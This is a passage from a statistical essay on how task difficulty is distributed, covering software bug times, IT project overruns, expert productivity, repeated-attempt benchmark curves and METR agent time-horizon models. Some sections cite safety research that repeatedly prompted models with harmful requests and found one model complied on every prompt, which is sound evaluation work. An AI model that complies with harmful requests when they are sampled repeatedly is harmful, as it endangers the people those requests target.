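With β = 1 this is the ordinary exponential. When β is below 1 the tail is heavy, though eventually thinner than a lognormal's. The stretched exponential fitted better than all four alternatives, with β = 0.33 for fixing bugs and 0.27 for passing them from one developer to another, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance. Bug trackers record dates instead of hours worked, so these times probably include a lot of waiting.

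A tail like this is very long even though it is not a power law. With β = 0.33, the 90th percentile is 38 times the median, and one bug in a thousand takes over about 1,100 times the median. If the median and 90th percentile were the same but the distribution were lognormal, one bug in a thousand would take over 6,500 times the median, and with a power law it would take over 1.3 million times the median.

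## What do project records and expert performance show?

Most of the task times covered so far are in hours, and the longest is about fifteen weeks. Project records extend to years of work and billions of dollars. They also provide stronger evidence for a power law than any set of timed tasks, although they don't quite measure task difficulty.

### Cost overruns in IT projects

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) draws on records of 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. About half came from US government agencies through freedom of information requests. The rest came from 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached, and some of the 29 were consultancies with many clients. The researchers could calculate the overrun, defined as the final cost divided by the budget, for 4,677 projects. The median overrun was 1.0,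 so the typical project came in on budget, but the mean was 1.8 and the largest was 280.

Using the methods of Clauset and colleagues, they found a power law with a tail index of 1.3 (reported as a density exponent of 2.3) among the 495 projects that cost more than twice their budget. The standard error is about 0.2, including uncertainty about where the tail starts. With this index, about 12% of the projects that double their budget should exceed it tenfold, and the worst of the 495 should have an overrun of around 240 times its budget, close to the actual 280.

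The power law passed two versions of the goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.27 and 0.18), while a lognormal failed both (p = 0.03 and 0.02). A likelihood-ratio test also favoured the power law (p < 0.001). That result is less decisive than it looks, because the test covered every project that went over budget, and neither curve describes the worst cases when fitted to all of these projects. The power law fitted this way has an index of 2.2 and predicts a largest overrun of only about 34. The lognormal does much worse, putting a project's chance of reaching 280 at about one in a trillion.

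The index falls as the threshold rises, from 2.2 for all projects over budget to 1.3 for those above twice the budget. It drops below 1 for thresholds between about 7 and 19 times the budget. In the METR suite, the index rose with the threshold. The fall here suggests a mixture of ordinary projects and a few that go wrong in some different way. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the tails for projects of different sizes, types and sources and found no significant differences.

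The true tail may be even heavier, because organisations rarely track the final cost of projects they cancel, which leaves many of the worst failures out of the sample.

For some projects, the researchers also had figures for effort and schedule:

| Overrun in | Projects | Power law starts at | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 4,677 | 2.0 times the estimate | 1.3 |
| Effort | 158 | 1.49 times | 1.6 |
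| Schedule | 962 | 1.08 times | 2.3 |

Effort is the closest of the three to task length, but 158 projects are too few to establish the shape of a tail. The evidence on schedules is mixed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite an earlier study of 106 projects at one company, in which Little found that the ratio of actual to estimated duration was lognormal.

### Overruns measure unforeseen difficulty

A schedule overrun is the ratio of actual to expected time, so a ten-year project that was expected to take ten years has an overrun of 1, however hard it was. The project with the cost overrun of 280 was a small workflow customisation that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000, which is less than the median project in the sample. Overruns also depend on whether the client's requirements change and on how organisations set budgets, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe as a matter of internal negotiation.

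People can predict much of the variation in how long tasks take. Estimates explained over 70% of the variance in actual hours in the company records analyzed in *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset*, and 52% in *The CESAW dataset*. In the SiP records, estimation errors were proportionally larger on bigger tasks. If the actual times for a given estimate are lognormal, the published averages imply a σ of about 0.65 for tasks estimated at one hour and about 1.0 for those estimated at 100 hours.

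Even so, a heavy tail in overruns affects the tail of final costs, because the final cost is the budget multiplied by the overrun. The product of two independent quantities has a tail at least as heavy as either of theirs. Overruns had similar tails in small, medium and large projects, so final costs should have a tail index of about 1.3 or lower. The summary figures are consistent with this. The largest budget was $594 million, about 850 times the median budget, while the most expensive project cost $8.7 billion, over 9,000 times the median cost.

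A project usually consists of several tasks, though, and its cost partly reflects how many were grouped into it. Whether it resembles a single long task depends on how closely its parts are connected. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think these connections explain the power law, because a problem in one component spreads to others that depend on it. They simulated projects with 300 components. In each of 5,000 runs, one random component overran by a random amount, and so did every component connected to it, directly or through others. The resulting overruns had a tail index of 1.5.

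Cascades could produce a heavy tail, but the simulation is only weak evidence that they produced this one. The researchers gave one component 75 connections and another 25, and took the maximum overrun of 280 from their own data. The simulated data also gave p = 0.07 in the goodness-of-fit test, which passes at the researchers' threshold of 0.05 but fails at the 0.1 that Clauset and colleagues use.

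### Schedules and issue trackers

*Emerge of scaling in project schedules* examines the planned durations of activities in 118 construction schedules, each with at least 1,000 activities, and finds that durations above ten days follow a power law with a tail index of around 1.5. The proposed explanation is that specialists keep dividing up the work. A simulation starts with two activities, then repeatedly picks one at random and replaces it with two that are half as long. With a million activities, the fitted tail index is 1.3.

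But this process gives little reason to prefer a power law to a lognormal. An activity halved j times has a length proportional to 2^(−j). With many activities, j is approximately normal, so the lengths are approximately lognormal. This lognormal is so wide that part of it looks straight on a logarithmic plot, as a power law does. Real schedules might still follow a power law, but their tail depends on where planners stopped dividing the work as well as on how hard the work was.

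Studies of individual activities tend to find lognormal distributions. *Activity delay patterns in project networks* (Vazquez, Marasinou and colleagues, 2023) found that delays in 180 construction schedules were lognormal after correcting for known risk factors. *Modeling activity times by the Parkinson distribution with a lognormal core* (Trietsch, Mazmanyan and colleagues, 2012) found that activity durations were also lognormal, after allowing for rounding and unreported early finishes. These results are compatible with a power law for whole projects, because correcting for risk factors removes some of the differences that a pooled sample keeps, and delays may spread from one activity to the next.

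Software issue trackers record even longer times. In *G-Issue* (2026), issues in the Spring Framework, a toolkit for Java programmers, took an average of 1,220 days to close, and one took 5,491 days. In the Eclipse project, whose bug-fixing times the previous section described as a stretched exponential, about half the bugs took under 100 hours to fix, but the mean was 1,238 hours (*Revealing Task Driven Knowledge Worker Behaviors in Open Source Software Communities*).

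As in the SiP records, waiting probably accounts for much of this. The Shape of Code blog post *Task backlog waiting times are power laws* (2022) reports that the time tasks wait before anyone starts them follows the same power law in a second data set as it does at SiP. *Towards an Interpretable Analysis for Estimating the Resolution Time of Software Issues* (2025) excludes this waiting by counting only the time an issue is marked "In Progress", but a developer can have several issues in progress at once.

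Time actually spent working looks quite different. Shape of Code's *Actual implementation times are often round numbers* (2021) fits a combination of two exponentials, which is not heavy-tailed, to the times from the CESAW project with the most tasks. However, CESAW coaches encouraged developers to finish two to four tasks a week, which gave developers a reason to split up long tasks. Staff at SiP likewise replaced large requests with sub-tasks and cancelled the originals. We therefore can't tell from either set of records how long the work would have taken as a single task.

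### How unequal is expert output?

Some tasks are hard because few people can do them at all, and measuring task length can miss this. Suppose any competent mathematician could prove one theorem in a month, but only one in a thousand could prove a second theorem in the same time. If researchers time only those who succeed, the two theorems look equally hard. Data on individual performance might show how rare the necessary ability is.

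In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) analysed 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They concluded that individual performance follows a power law rather than a normal distribution. According to SHRM, a human resources association, the measures included journal publications, awards and nominations, re-elections, and sporting scores and wins.

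Critics objected to the choice of measures. *If you redefine “performance,” magical things happen* (2015), a blog post by mathbabe, argues that the result comes from the definition of performance. The post starts by imagining a competition between talented people who have all prepared hard. If only the winner gets an award, a count of awards will be very unequal even when the competitors are almost equally good.

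The apparent distribution of performance also depends on who is sampled. Marritt's *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think* describes a 2014 reply by Beck, Beatty and Sackett, which examined samples taken only from the upper tail of a normal distribution. Professional athletes and published researchers are plausible examples. Such a sample is heavily skewed, with most people just above the cut-off and a few far above it, so a normal curve fits it badly. This selection could explain why a power law fit better than a normal curve, but it could not produce a real power law, because the upper part of a normal distribution still has a thinner tail than an exponential.

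A better test includes other skewed distributions. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared seven distributions on 229 samples totalling about 625,000 people, and added ordinary jobs such as bank tellers, call centre workers and grocery checkers. In 75% of the samples, the best description was either an exponential or a power law with an exponential cut-off. This result helped to overturn the main conclusion of the 2012 paper, which Aguinis had also co-written. The 75% figure combines two quite different shapes, though, because a power law with a distant cut-off can behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over most of the range that matters.

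If output measured ability directly, a thinner tail would mean that fewer people could do the hardest tasks. For example, if one person in a thousand reaches some level of ability, one in a million reaches twice that level under an exponential tail starting at zero, compared with one in 4,000 under a power law of index 2.

Output is a poor measure of ability, however. A researcher may have published 300 papers that many colleagues could have written. Early success brings grants, students and better problems, so two equally able people can end up with very different output because one of them was lucky. Opportunity matters even within one company. Jørgensen, in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, cites a 12-year record of almost 200 programmers on one application, in which the most productive quarter completed 77% of the tasks. But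 some of the programmers did not work on it full-time. Such records are consistent with very few people being able to do the hardest tasks, but they can't show how many people can.

### Differences between people and differences between tasks

Giving everyone the same task removes much of the effect of opportunity. Jørgensen collected four data sets, covering 21 programming tasks, in which developers had to solve the same tasks to an acceptable standard. The lognormal and the power law with an exponential cut-off best fitted productivity, defined as one divided by the time taken. The faster half of developers were on average 2.44 times as productive as the slower half. About 30% of the variance came from the same developer doing relatively well on one task and badly on another. Jørgensen found no sign that the best developers pulled further ahead with experience.

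Completion times vary much less between people doing the same task than between different tasks. Jørgensen's average coefficient of variation, 0.55, corresponds to a lognormal with σ of about 0.5. Jørgensen also cites a review of 61 programming experiments, which found that the typical time of the slowest quarter was five times that of the fastest quarter. This implies a σ of about 0.7. With these values, one developer in a thousand takes more than about five to nine times as long as the median developer, while with the σ of 1.9 estimated for the METR suite, one task in a thousand takes more than about 350 times as long as the median task.

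Confusing differences between people with differences between tasks matters most when the recorded times span a narrow range. If each task has only one recorded time, the variance of the log times is the sum of the variances from both sources. Differences between people could account for a third to two thirds of the variance in the developer study, where σ was 0.85, so its tasks may differ less than their recorded times do. In the METR suite, they could account for at most about 14%. They would not change the index of a true power-law tail, because multiplying each task's length by an independent lognormal factor leaves the index the same.

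The spread between people may be larger on harder tasks. The developers could finish all 21 of Jørgensen's tasks, but on a task that some people would never finish, the spread has no upper limit. In an earlier study by Jørgensen, one developer completed a web development project in under a week, while others took several weeks or months.

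## How is difficulty spread across benchmark questions?

Human working times can't measure the difficulty of a task that nobody finishes. For AI models, a researcher can instead measure difficulty by running the same model on the same problem thousands of times and counting the successes. The resulting first-try success rates show how difficulty varies across a benchmark, at least for that model.

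### A power law made of exponentials

In 2024, one team gave language models thousands of attempts at maths and coding problems, and another repeatedly tested whether models would comply with harmful requests. Both found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law, ak^(−b), where k is the number of attempts per problem. Once most problems have been solved, this quantity is almost the same as the share still unsolved. For example, if 5% are unsolved, it is 0.051.

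*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is puzzling. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it is still unsolved after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. With p = 1%, that chance halves every 69 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the failure rate did fall exponentially on each individual problem.

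The explanation is that the benchmark average mixes problems with very different success rates. The easy ones are soon solved, so the hardest ones make up more and more of what is left. If f(p) is the density of first-try success rates across the benchmark, then

share unsolved after k attempts = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp.

When k is large, only problems with a very small p are left, and for these (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Suppose that near zero the density behaves like C × p^(b−1). Substituting z = kp takes a factor of k^(−b) outside the integral, which leaves

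share unsolved ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is just a constant for a given b. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions. The benchmark follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of success rates near zero behaves like p^(b−1).

If no problem has a success rate below some positive minimum, the unsolved share eventually falls exponentially. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that the share also falls faster than any power law if the density of success rates p shrinks at least as fast as e^(−c/p^α) as p approaches zero, for some positive c and α.

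### The same tail, counted in attempts

A problem needs 1/p attempts on average. The share of problems that need more than n attempts on average is therefore the integral of C × p^(b−1) from 0 to 1/n, which is (C/b) × n^(−b). This is a Pareto tail with index b, so the exponent of the repeated-attempt curve is a tail index for difficulty when difficulty is measured in expected attempts instead of hours.

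A tail index of 0.3 means a very heavy tail. Bay and Yearick (2026) note in *When More Sampling Hurts* that halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is about ten times as many when the index b is 0.3. If 40% of problems are unsolved after 10 attempts, 20% will be unsolved after 100, 10% after 1,000 and 5% after 10,000. If every problem had the same success rate instead, and 40% were unsolved after 10 attempts, only about 0.01% would be unsolved after 100.

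When the index is below 1, the mean number of attempts needed to solve a problem is infinite. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) worked out what this implies for dividing a limited budget among many problems. If the model keeps trying each problem until it succeeds, a few very hard ones use up most of the budget, and the number solved grows only as the budget to the power b. It is better to try every unsolved problem once, then repeat with those still unsolved. On a set of real software issues, this method solved as many problems as the first with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts.

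The formulas of Meir and colleagues also imply that, after a large number n of failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is roughly b/n. With b = 0.3, a model that has failed a problem 1,000 times has about one chance in 3,300 of solving it on the next attempt.

### How strong is the evidence?

Schaeffer and colleagues reused the data from the two 2024 teams. The maths data covered attempts by Pythia, a family of fairly weak open models, at 128 problems from the MATH competition benchmark. The safety data covered 159 test prompts and models from the Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 families. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the success rates with a scaled Kumaraswamy distribution, which resembles the better-known beta distribution and has a scale parameter that sets the highest possible success rate. That maximum was often only 0.01 or 0.1. The fits were good, and the exponents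 they implied were close to those from fitting a line to the repeated-attempt curve, especially for the maths problems.

One model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, had no such tail. It failed the safety test on every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, so none of its failures were extremely rare. Its curve fell faster than any power law, as the theorem predicts.

This is good evidence that success rates vary enormously, but weaker evidence that they follow a power law. The Kumaraswamy and beta distributions both behave like a power of the success rate p near zero, whatever their parameters. A good fit therefore does not show that a power law describes the hardest problems better than a lognormal would.

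The hardest problems have the least data. If a model has 10,000 attempts at a problem and never succeeds, its success rate could be one in 20,000, one in a billion or zero. Schaeffer and colleagues counted the problems in this group and chose a curve that gives the group the right total probability, but the curve's shape within the group comes from the distribution they assumed. If some of these problems are impossible for the model, the share left unsolved will level off as attempts increase instead of continuing to fall.

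*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) criticised the earlier fits, although Kazdan and Schaeffer worked on both papers. When the earlier method was applied to artificial success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, it put too many problems at the hard end. On real data, it consistently underestimated how many problems a model would solve with many attempts. The new method predicts better, but it fits a beta distribution, so it also assumes a power law for success rates near zero.

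They also explain how the exponent can change beyond the range of the data. For example, if the unsolved share after k attempts is 0.5/k + 0.01/k^0.1, the first term is about six times as large as the second at 10 attempts, and the curve looks like a power law with exponent 1. By 10,000 attempts, the second term is about 80 times as large as the first and the exponent is close to 0.1, so a researcher who stopped at 10 attempts would miss the heavy tail.

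*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts per problem determine only the first n moments of the distribution of success rates, however many problems there are. With one attempt per problem, we learn only the average success rate. If that average is 50%, the model might have an even chance on every problem, in which case it would solve 75% of them within two attempts. Or it might always solve half the problems and never solve the rest, so a second attempt would add nothing. This limit matters for forecasts of rare behaviour, which a later section covers.

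The theorem's assumption that each problem has a fixed success rate does hold up well. Bay and Yearick tested it using five separate runs of a small Llama model on 500 maths problems, with 256 attempts per problem in each run. The success rates varied between runs barely more than chance would produce.

### Do newer models show the same tail?

There is much less evidence on stronger models. Meir and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, on 164 programming problems. They could not estimate one for Llama 3.3 70B or for gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, because both solved almost all the problems within a few attempts.

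The maths problems have the same limitation. In the 2024 data that Bay and Yearick reanalysed, Llama 3 8B solved 27% of its MATH problems on a typical first attempt and the larger Llama 3 70B solved 48%. After 10,000 attempts, both had solved 98%. The benchmark samples in these data contain only 100 to 200 problems, so the remaining 2% is two to four problems. These might be the start of a long tail, or they might be impossible for these models or have wrong answer keys.

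Harder benchmarks leave more problems unsolved, but attempts at them are expensive. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of visual software engineering, gave GPT-6 Astra three attempts at each of 29 game tasks. The model solved 11 on the first attempt, 17 within two and 18 within three. It solved ten tasks on every attempt. If all 29 had been equally hard, about 24% would have remained unsolved after three attempts, but 38% did. So difficulty varies for a 2026 model too, but three attempts are too few to distinguish tasks that need ten attempts from tasks that need a million.

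The exponent depends on the model as well as the benchmark, and a problem in the tail for Pythia may be easy for a current model. Researchers need a scale that covers many models to compare problems independently of any one of them.

### One scale for questions and models

Item response theory, the exam model from the first section, provides such a scale. Researchers fit its S-shaped curve to a table of which models answered which questions correctly, to estimate an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b for each question. This works better than ranking questions by how many models fail them, because a question that only weak models fail is easier than one that the strongest models fail.

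Researchers now apply item response theory to large sets of questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), for example, covers up to 192 models and 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) sets out the method's main assumptions, which are that a single underlying ability accounts for most of a model's performance on a task, and that its results on different questions are independent once we know that ability. Independence can be doubtful for AI benchmarks, for example if several questions depend on understanding the same code.

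The difficulty scale has no natural unit or zero point because the predictions depend only on a(θ − b), where θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving a, or adding 5 to every ability and difficulty, leaves each predicted probability unchanged. The shape of the difficulty distribution also depends on which curve we choose. If we stretched the hard end of the scale and stretched the S-shaped curve to match, the model would fit exactly as well. Right and wrong answers alone therefore can't show whether difficulty is heavy-tailed.

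The difficulty of a question can be measured by the number of attempts needed to answer it correctly. With a = 1, an AI of ability θ needs an expected 1 + e^(b−θ) attempts at a question of difficulty b, so for a hard question each extra unit of b multiplies the attempts needed by about 2.7. Because b therefore measures attempts on a logarithmic scale, a lognormal tail in attempts becomes a normal tail in b, and a power-law tail becomes an exponential one.

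The table compares the power law from the earlier example with a normal distribution of item difficulty chosen to match it at 10 and 10,000 attempts.

| Expected attempts | Problems needing more: power law | Problems needing more: normal item difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 20% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 million | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 100 million | 0.3% | 0.03% |

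Between 10 and 10,000 attempts, the two differ by at most about three percentage points, which is roughly the sampling error for 128 problems. At 100 million attempts, they differ by a factor of about twelve.

In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated question difficulty for 25 benchmarks in areas including maths, coding, science and medicine. For most benchmarks, they used 12 models, with up to 32 attempts per question. They rescaled each benchmark so that its easiest question was 0 and its hardest 1, then calculated how far its questions would have to move, on average, to be evenly spread. This average distance ranged from 0.036 for a set of 45 agent tasks to 0.178 for a science quiz of 4,241 questions, and was at least 0.10 for ten of the benchmarks.

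These figures give a rough check on the shape of the distribution. For a benchmark of 500 questions, a normal distribution would give about 0.12, and a symmetrical distribution with exponential tails would give about 0.17. Benchmarks with 350 to 750 questions have values from 0.06 to 0.16, so most questions are not bunched at the easy end with a few extreme outliers. But a lopsided distribution can also raise the figure, and the comparison reflects the bulk of the questions much more than the hardest few, so it cannot rule out either tail. The rescaling also removes any information about how hard the hardest question is compared with problems outside the benchmark.

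### Converting item difficulty into hours

Difficulty can also be measured in human working time. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) fitted one item response model to several benchmarks, including METR's 170 tasks with known or estimated human times. Item difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, and the line accounted for 81% of the variation in log time.

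If this line continues into the tail, item difficulty measures hours, as well as attempts, on a logarithmic scale. Liu and colleagues fitted the line between difficulty and time, not the distribution of difficulty, so their result favours neither a lognormal nor a power law. It does support measuring difficulty in doublings of task length when predicting AI performance.

The line is less reliable for the hardest tasks. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, predicted times accounted for only 45% of the variation in recorded human times, though 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) uses a more flexible model, in which the relationship between difficulty and time can bend and tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. A bend at the hard end would change the shape of the tail when difficulty is converted into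 hours. Predicted times also vary less than real ones. If the line accounts for 81% of the variance in log time, the predicted log times have a standard deviation 10% smaller than the true ones, which makes the tail look slightly too thin.

### How benchmark design cuts off both ends

Benchmark builders have good reasons to leave out very easy and very hard questions. Questions that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, do not help rank the models. Builders also need a way to mark the answers, which usually means that someone has already solved the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the distributions they found arise partly because builders aim for a spread of difficulty that is neither too easy nor too hard. They also suspected that researchers are more likely to study and report results that form a neat power law.

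Analysts often remove more hard questions later. Liu and colleagues kept only the Cybench tasks that at least one model had solved. If every model fails a task, we know only that it is too hard for all of them, so any estimate of its difficulty depends largely on the analyst's prior assumptions. Tadepalli similarly excluded METR tasks that no human had completed. Both exclusions are sensible for estimating the difficulty of ordinary tasks, but they remove the tasks that matter most for estimating the tail.

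Dropping easy problems from a benchmark distorts the measured tail much less than dropping hard ones. In the power-law example, 40%, 20% and 10% of problems need more than 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. If the builders drop every problem that needs 10 attempts or fewer, the shares become 100%, 50% and 25%. They still halve with each tenfold increase in attempts, so the index is unchanged. If the builders instead drop every problem that needs more than 10,000 attempts, the shares become 37%, 16% and 5%, and then fall to zero. The index then appears to rise with the threshold, as it also would for a lognormal. A benchmark with a thin tail may therefore come from a heavy-tailed population of problems.

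Some benchmark builders now deliberately choose how difficulty is spread across their questions. Sun and colleagues found that eight of the 25 benchmarks they studied had a gap covering at least a tenth of the difficulty range, where a model could improve without its score changing much. They used a language model to rewrite existing questions so that the new versions fell inside the gaps, and human experts checked the results. This expanded the 2024 edition of AIME, an American maths competition, from 30 questions to 50. The new questions make the benchmark better at tracking progress, but they all lie between the easiest and hardest original questions in difficulty, so they don't extend the tail.

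## Why do AI agents fail some tasks and pass others of the same length?

Tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI agent. According to METR, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of them.

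An agent may fail because of bad luck during the attempt, or because the task is unusually hard for its length. If tasks of equal length differ widely in difficulty, task lengths alone can understate how hard the hardest tasks are for an AI.

### The success curve

For each agent, METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task of length t:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. Each time the task length doubles, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) are multiplied by 2^(−β). With β = 1 the odds halve, so an agent succeeds on 50% of tasks at its horizon, 33% at twice the horizon and 20% at four times. A smaller β makes the curve flatter, with more successes beyond the horizon but also more failures below it.

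The curve comes from the exam model, not from a theory of how agents fail, and real success rates are less smooth. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AIs. In that range, length is a weak predictor of which tasks an agent will pass.

### A half-life for AI agents

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of the curve in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose a task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any of them ruins the whole. The *hazard* is the chance of failing in the next moment of a task, given no failure so far. Ord measured these moments in human working time, and assumed that the hazard stays constant throughout. Success then falls exponentially:

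S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own. It is also simpler. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) points out that METR's curve uses an extra free parameter for each model to avoid assuming exponential decay. The half-life model predicts that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1/70 of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR's 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

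The model fitted people less well. They completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from mistakes, but added that pooling people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, also divided tasks into steps but did not require a constant hazard. The chance of completing n steps is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The negative logarithm of this product is the sum of the steps' *surprisals*, where a step's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its chance of success. Ududec let this sum grow as a power of task length and adjusted it for the model and the task.

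Ududec wanted to explain a pattern in the errors of METR's curve. Some groups of AI models do better or worse than the curve predicts on the same tasks, and some groups of tasks are easier or harder than it predicts for the same models. Ududec's version, which accounts for the steps more flexibly, removed the pattern among models but not the one among tasks. Tasks therefore still differ in ways it doesn't capture, though this could partly reflect how METR assembled its suite.

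### Does the hazard fall during a task?

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has the same formula as the stretched exponential that described bug-fixing times:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ).

Here s sets the scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ = 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model, with values between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and was 0.37 for people. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but their κ was no different. Hamilton interpreted the gap between people and AI to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to survive the first few minutes rarely fails later, whereas an AI keeps making random errors.

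These results changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard. A curve with an extra parameter always fits better, but Ord was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model.

However, the Weibull curve and METR's curve each fitted better for seven of the models Hamilton compared. The two curves are nearly the same in the middle but differ at the extremes. Ord noted that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's, and that one cannot tell from the data which is right.

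Reading κ as a change during a task has a more basic problem. METR records whether an agent completed each task, and each task has only one length. The curve therefore compares success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks, rather than tracking an agent's progress through any one task.

### How unequal tasks can produce the same curve

Suppose that an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 4 hours. The agent completes 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks, whereas it would complete only 20% (45% squared) of two-hour tasks if all tasks had the same constant hazard. It already fails nearly all hard tasks at one hour, so most of the additional failures at two hours are on easy tasks, where the hazard is low. The pooled hazard therefore falls with task length,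 although the hazard on each task is constant. Benchmark averages follow a power law in the number of attempts for the same reason.

Statisticians call such hidden differences in difficulty *frailty*. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that they can reproduce METR's curve exactly whenever β is 1 or less. The case β = 1 takes one line. If the constant hazard λ varies between tasks with an exponential distribution of mean 1/h, the average success rate is

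∫ e^(−λt) × h e^(−λh) dλ = h / (h + t) = 1 / (1 + t/h).

Zhao proved more generally that if the hazards of all tasks follow the same Weibull shape k but differ by a hidden multiplier, METR's curve with slope β is possible for any k of at least β, and for no smaller k. If β is 0.6, the hazard within each task could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2), and researchers cannot tell which from the curve, however precisely they measure it. Likewise, the κ in Hamilton's Weibull fits is only a lower limit on k. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards (k = 1) and hidden differences in difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53.

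If hazards within tasks are constant and β is below 1, hidden difficulty must have a very heavy tail. On very short tasks, METR's curve has a failure rate of about (t/h)^β. An agent usually fails a task that short only if the task's hazard is around 1/t or higher. The share of tasks with a hazard above x must therefore fall roughly as (xh)^(−β), a power law with tail index β, which has an infinite mean when β is below 1. But this argument relies on failures on very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could cause many of those failures.

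### Applying the check to METR's horizons

The slope β can be calculated from the published 50% horizon, h, and 80% horizon. On METR's curve, success is 80% at the task length t where (t/h)^β = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is 4^(−1/β) times the 50% horizon. This means β is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The first two rows of the table use horizons that METR published in 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes comes from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relayed METR's results. The other rows follow from Zhao's own fits to the runs that METR released for its current suite.

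| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 0.18 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.6 hours | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 0.18 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7.8 hours | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 hours | 0.13 | 0.7 |

All the ratios are below the 0.32 that a single constant hazard predicts. The ratios for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro are too close to a quarter to tell whether they are above or below it. Nine of the ten strongest models that Zhao analysed on the current suite had an estimated β below 1, so constant hazards and hidden differences could explain their curves.

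These slopes are uncertain. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, and Zhao gives no intervals for β. The slopes also depend on the choice of tasks. Zhao's estimate for GPT-5 was 1.1 on METR's older suite, which would rule out a mixture of constant hazards, and 0.8 on the current one. In a separate note on modelling choices, METR (2026) found that a mistake in its fitting had made every curve slightly too shallow, which generally lowered the 80% horizons. METR corrected the mistake in March 2026, after publishing the figures in the first two rows.

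The three models with the longest horizons have the flattest curves. This could reflect a real change in how agents fail, but METR has few tasks long enough to challenge these models, so their slopes depend heavily on the shorter tasks they still fail. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, so it may be even harder to check whether the change is real for newer models.

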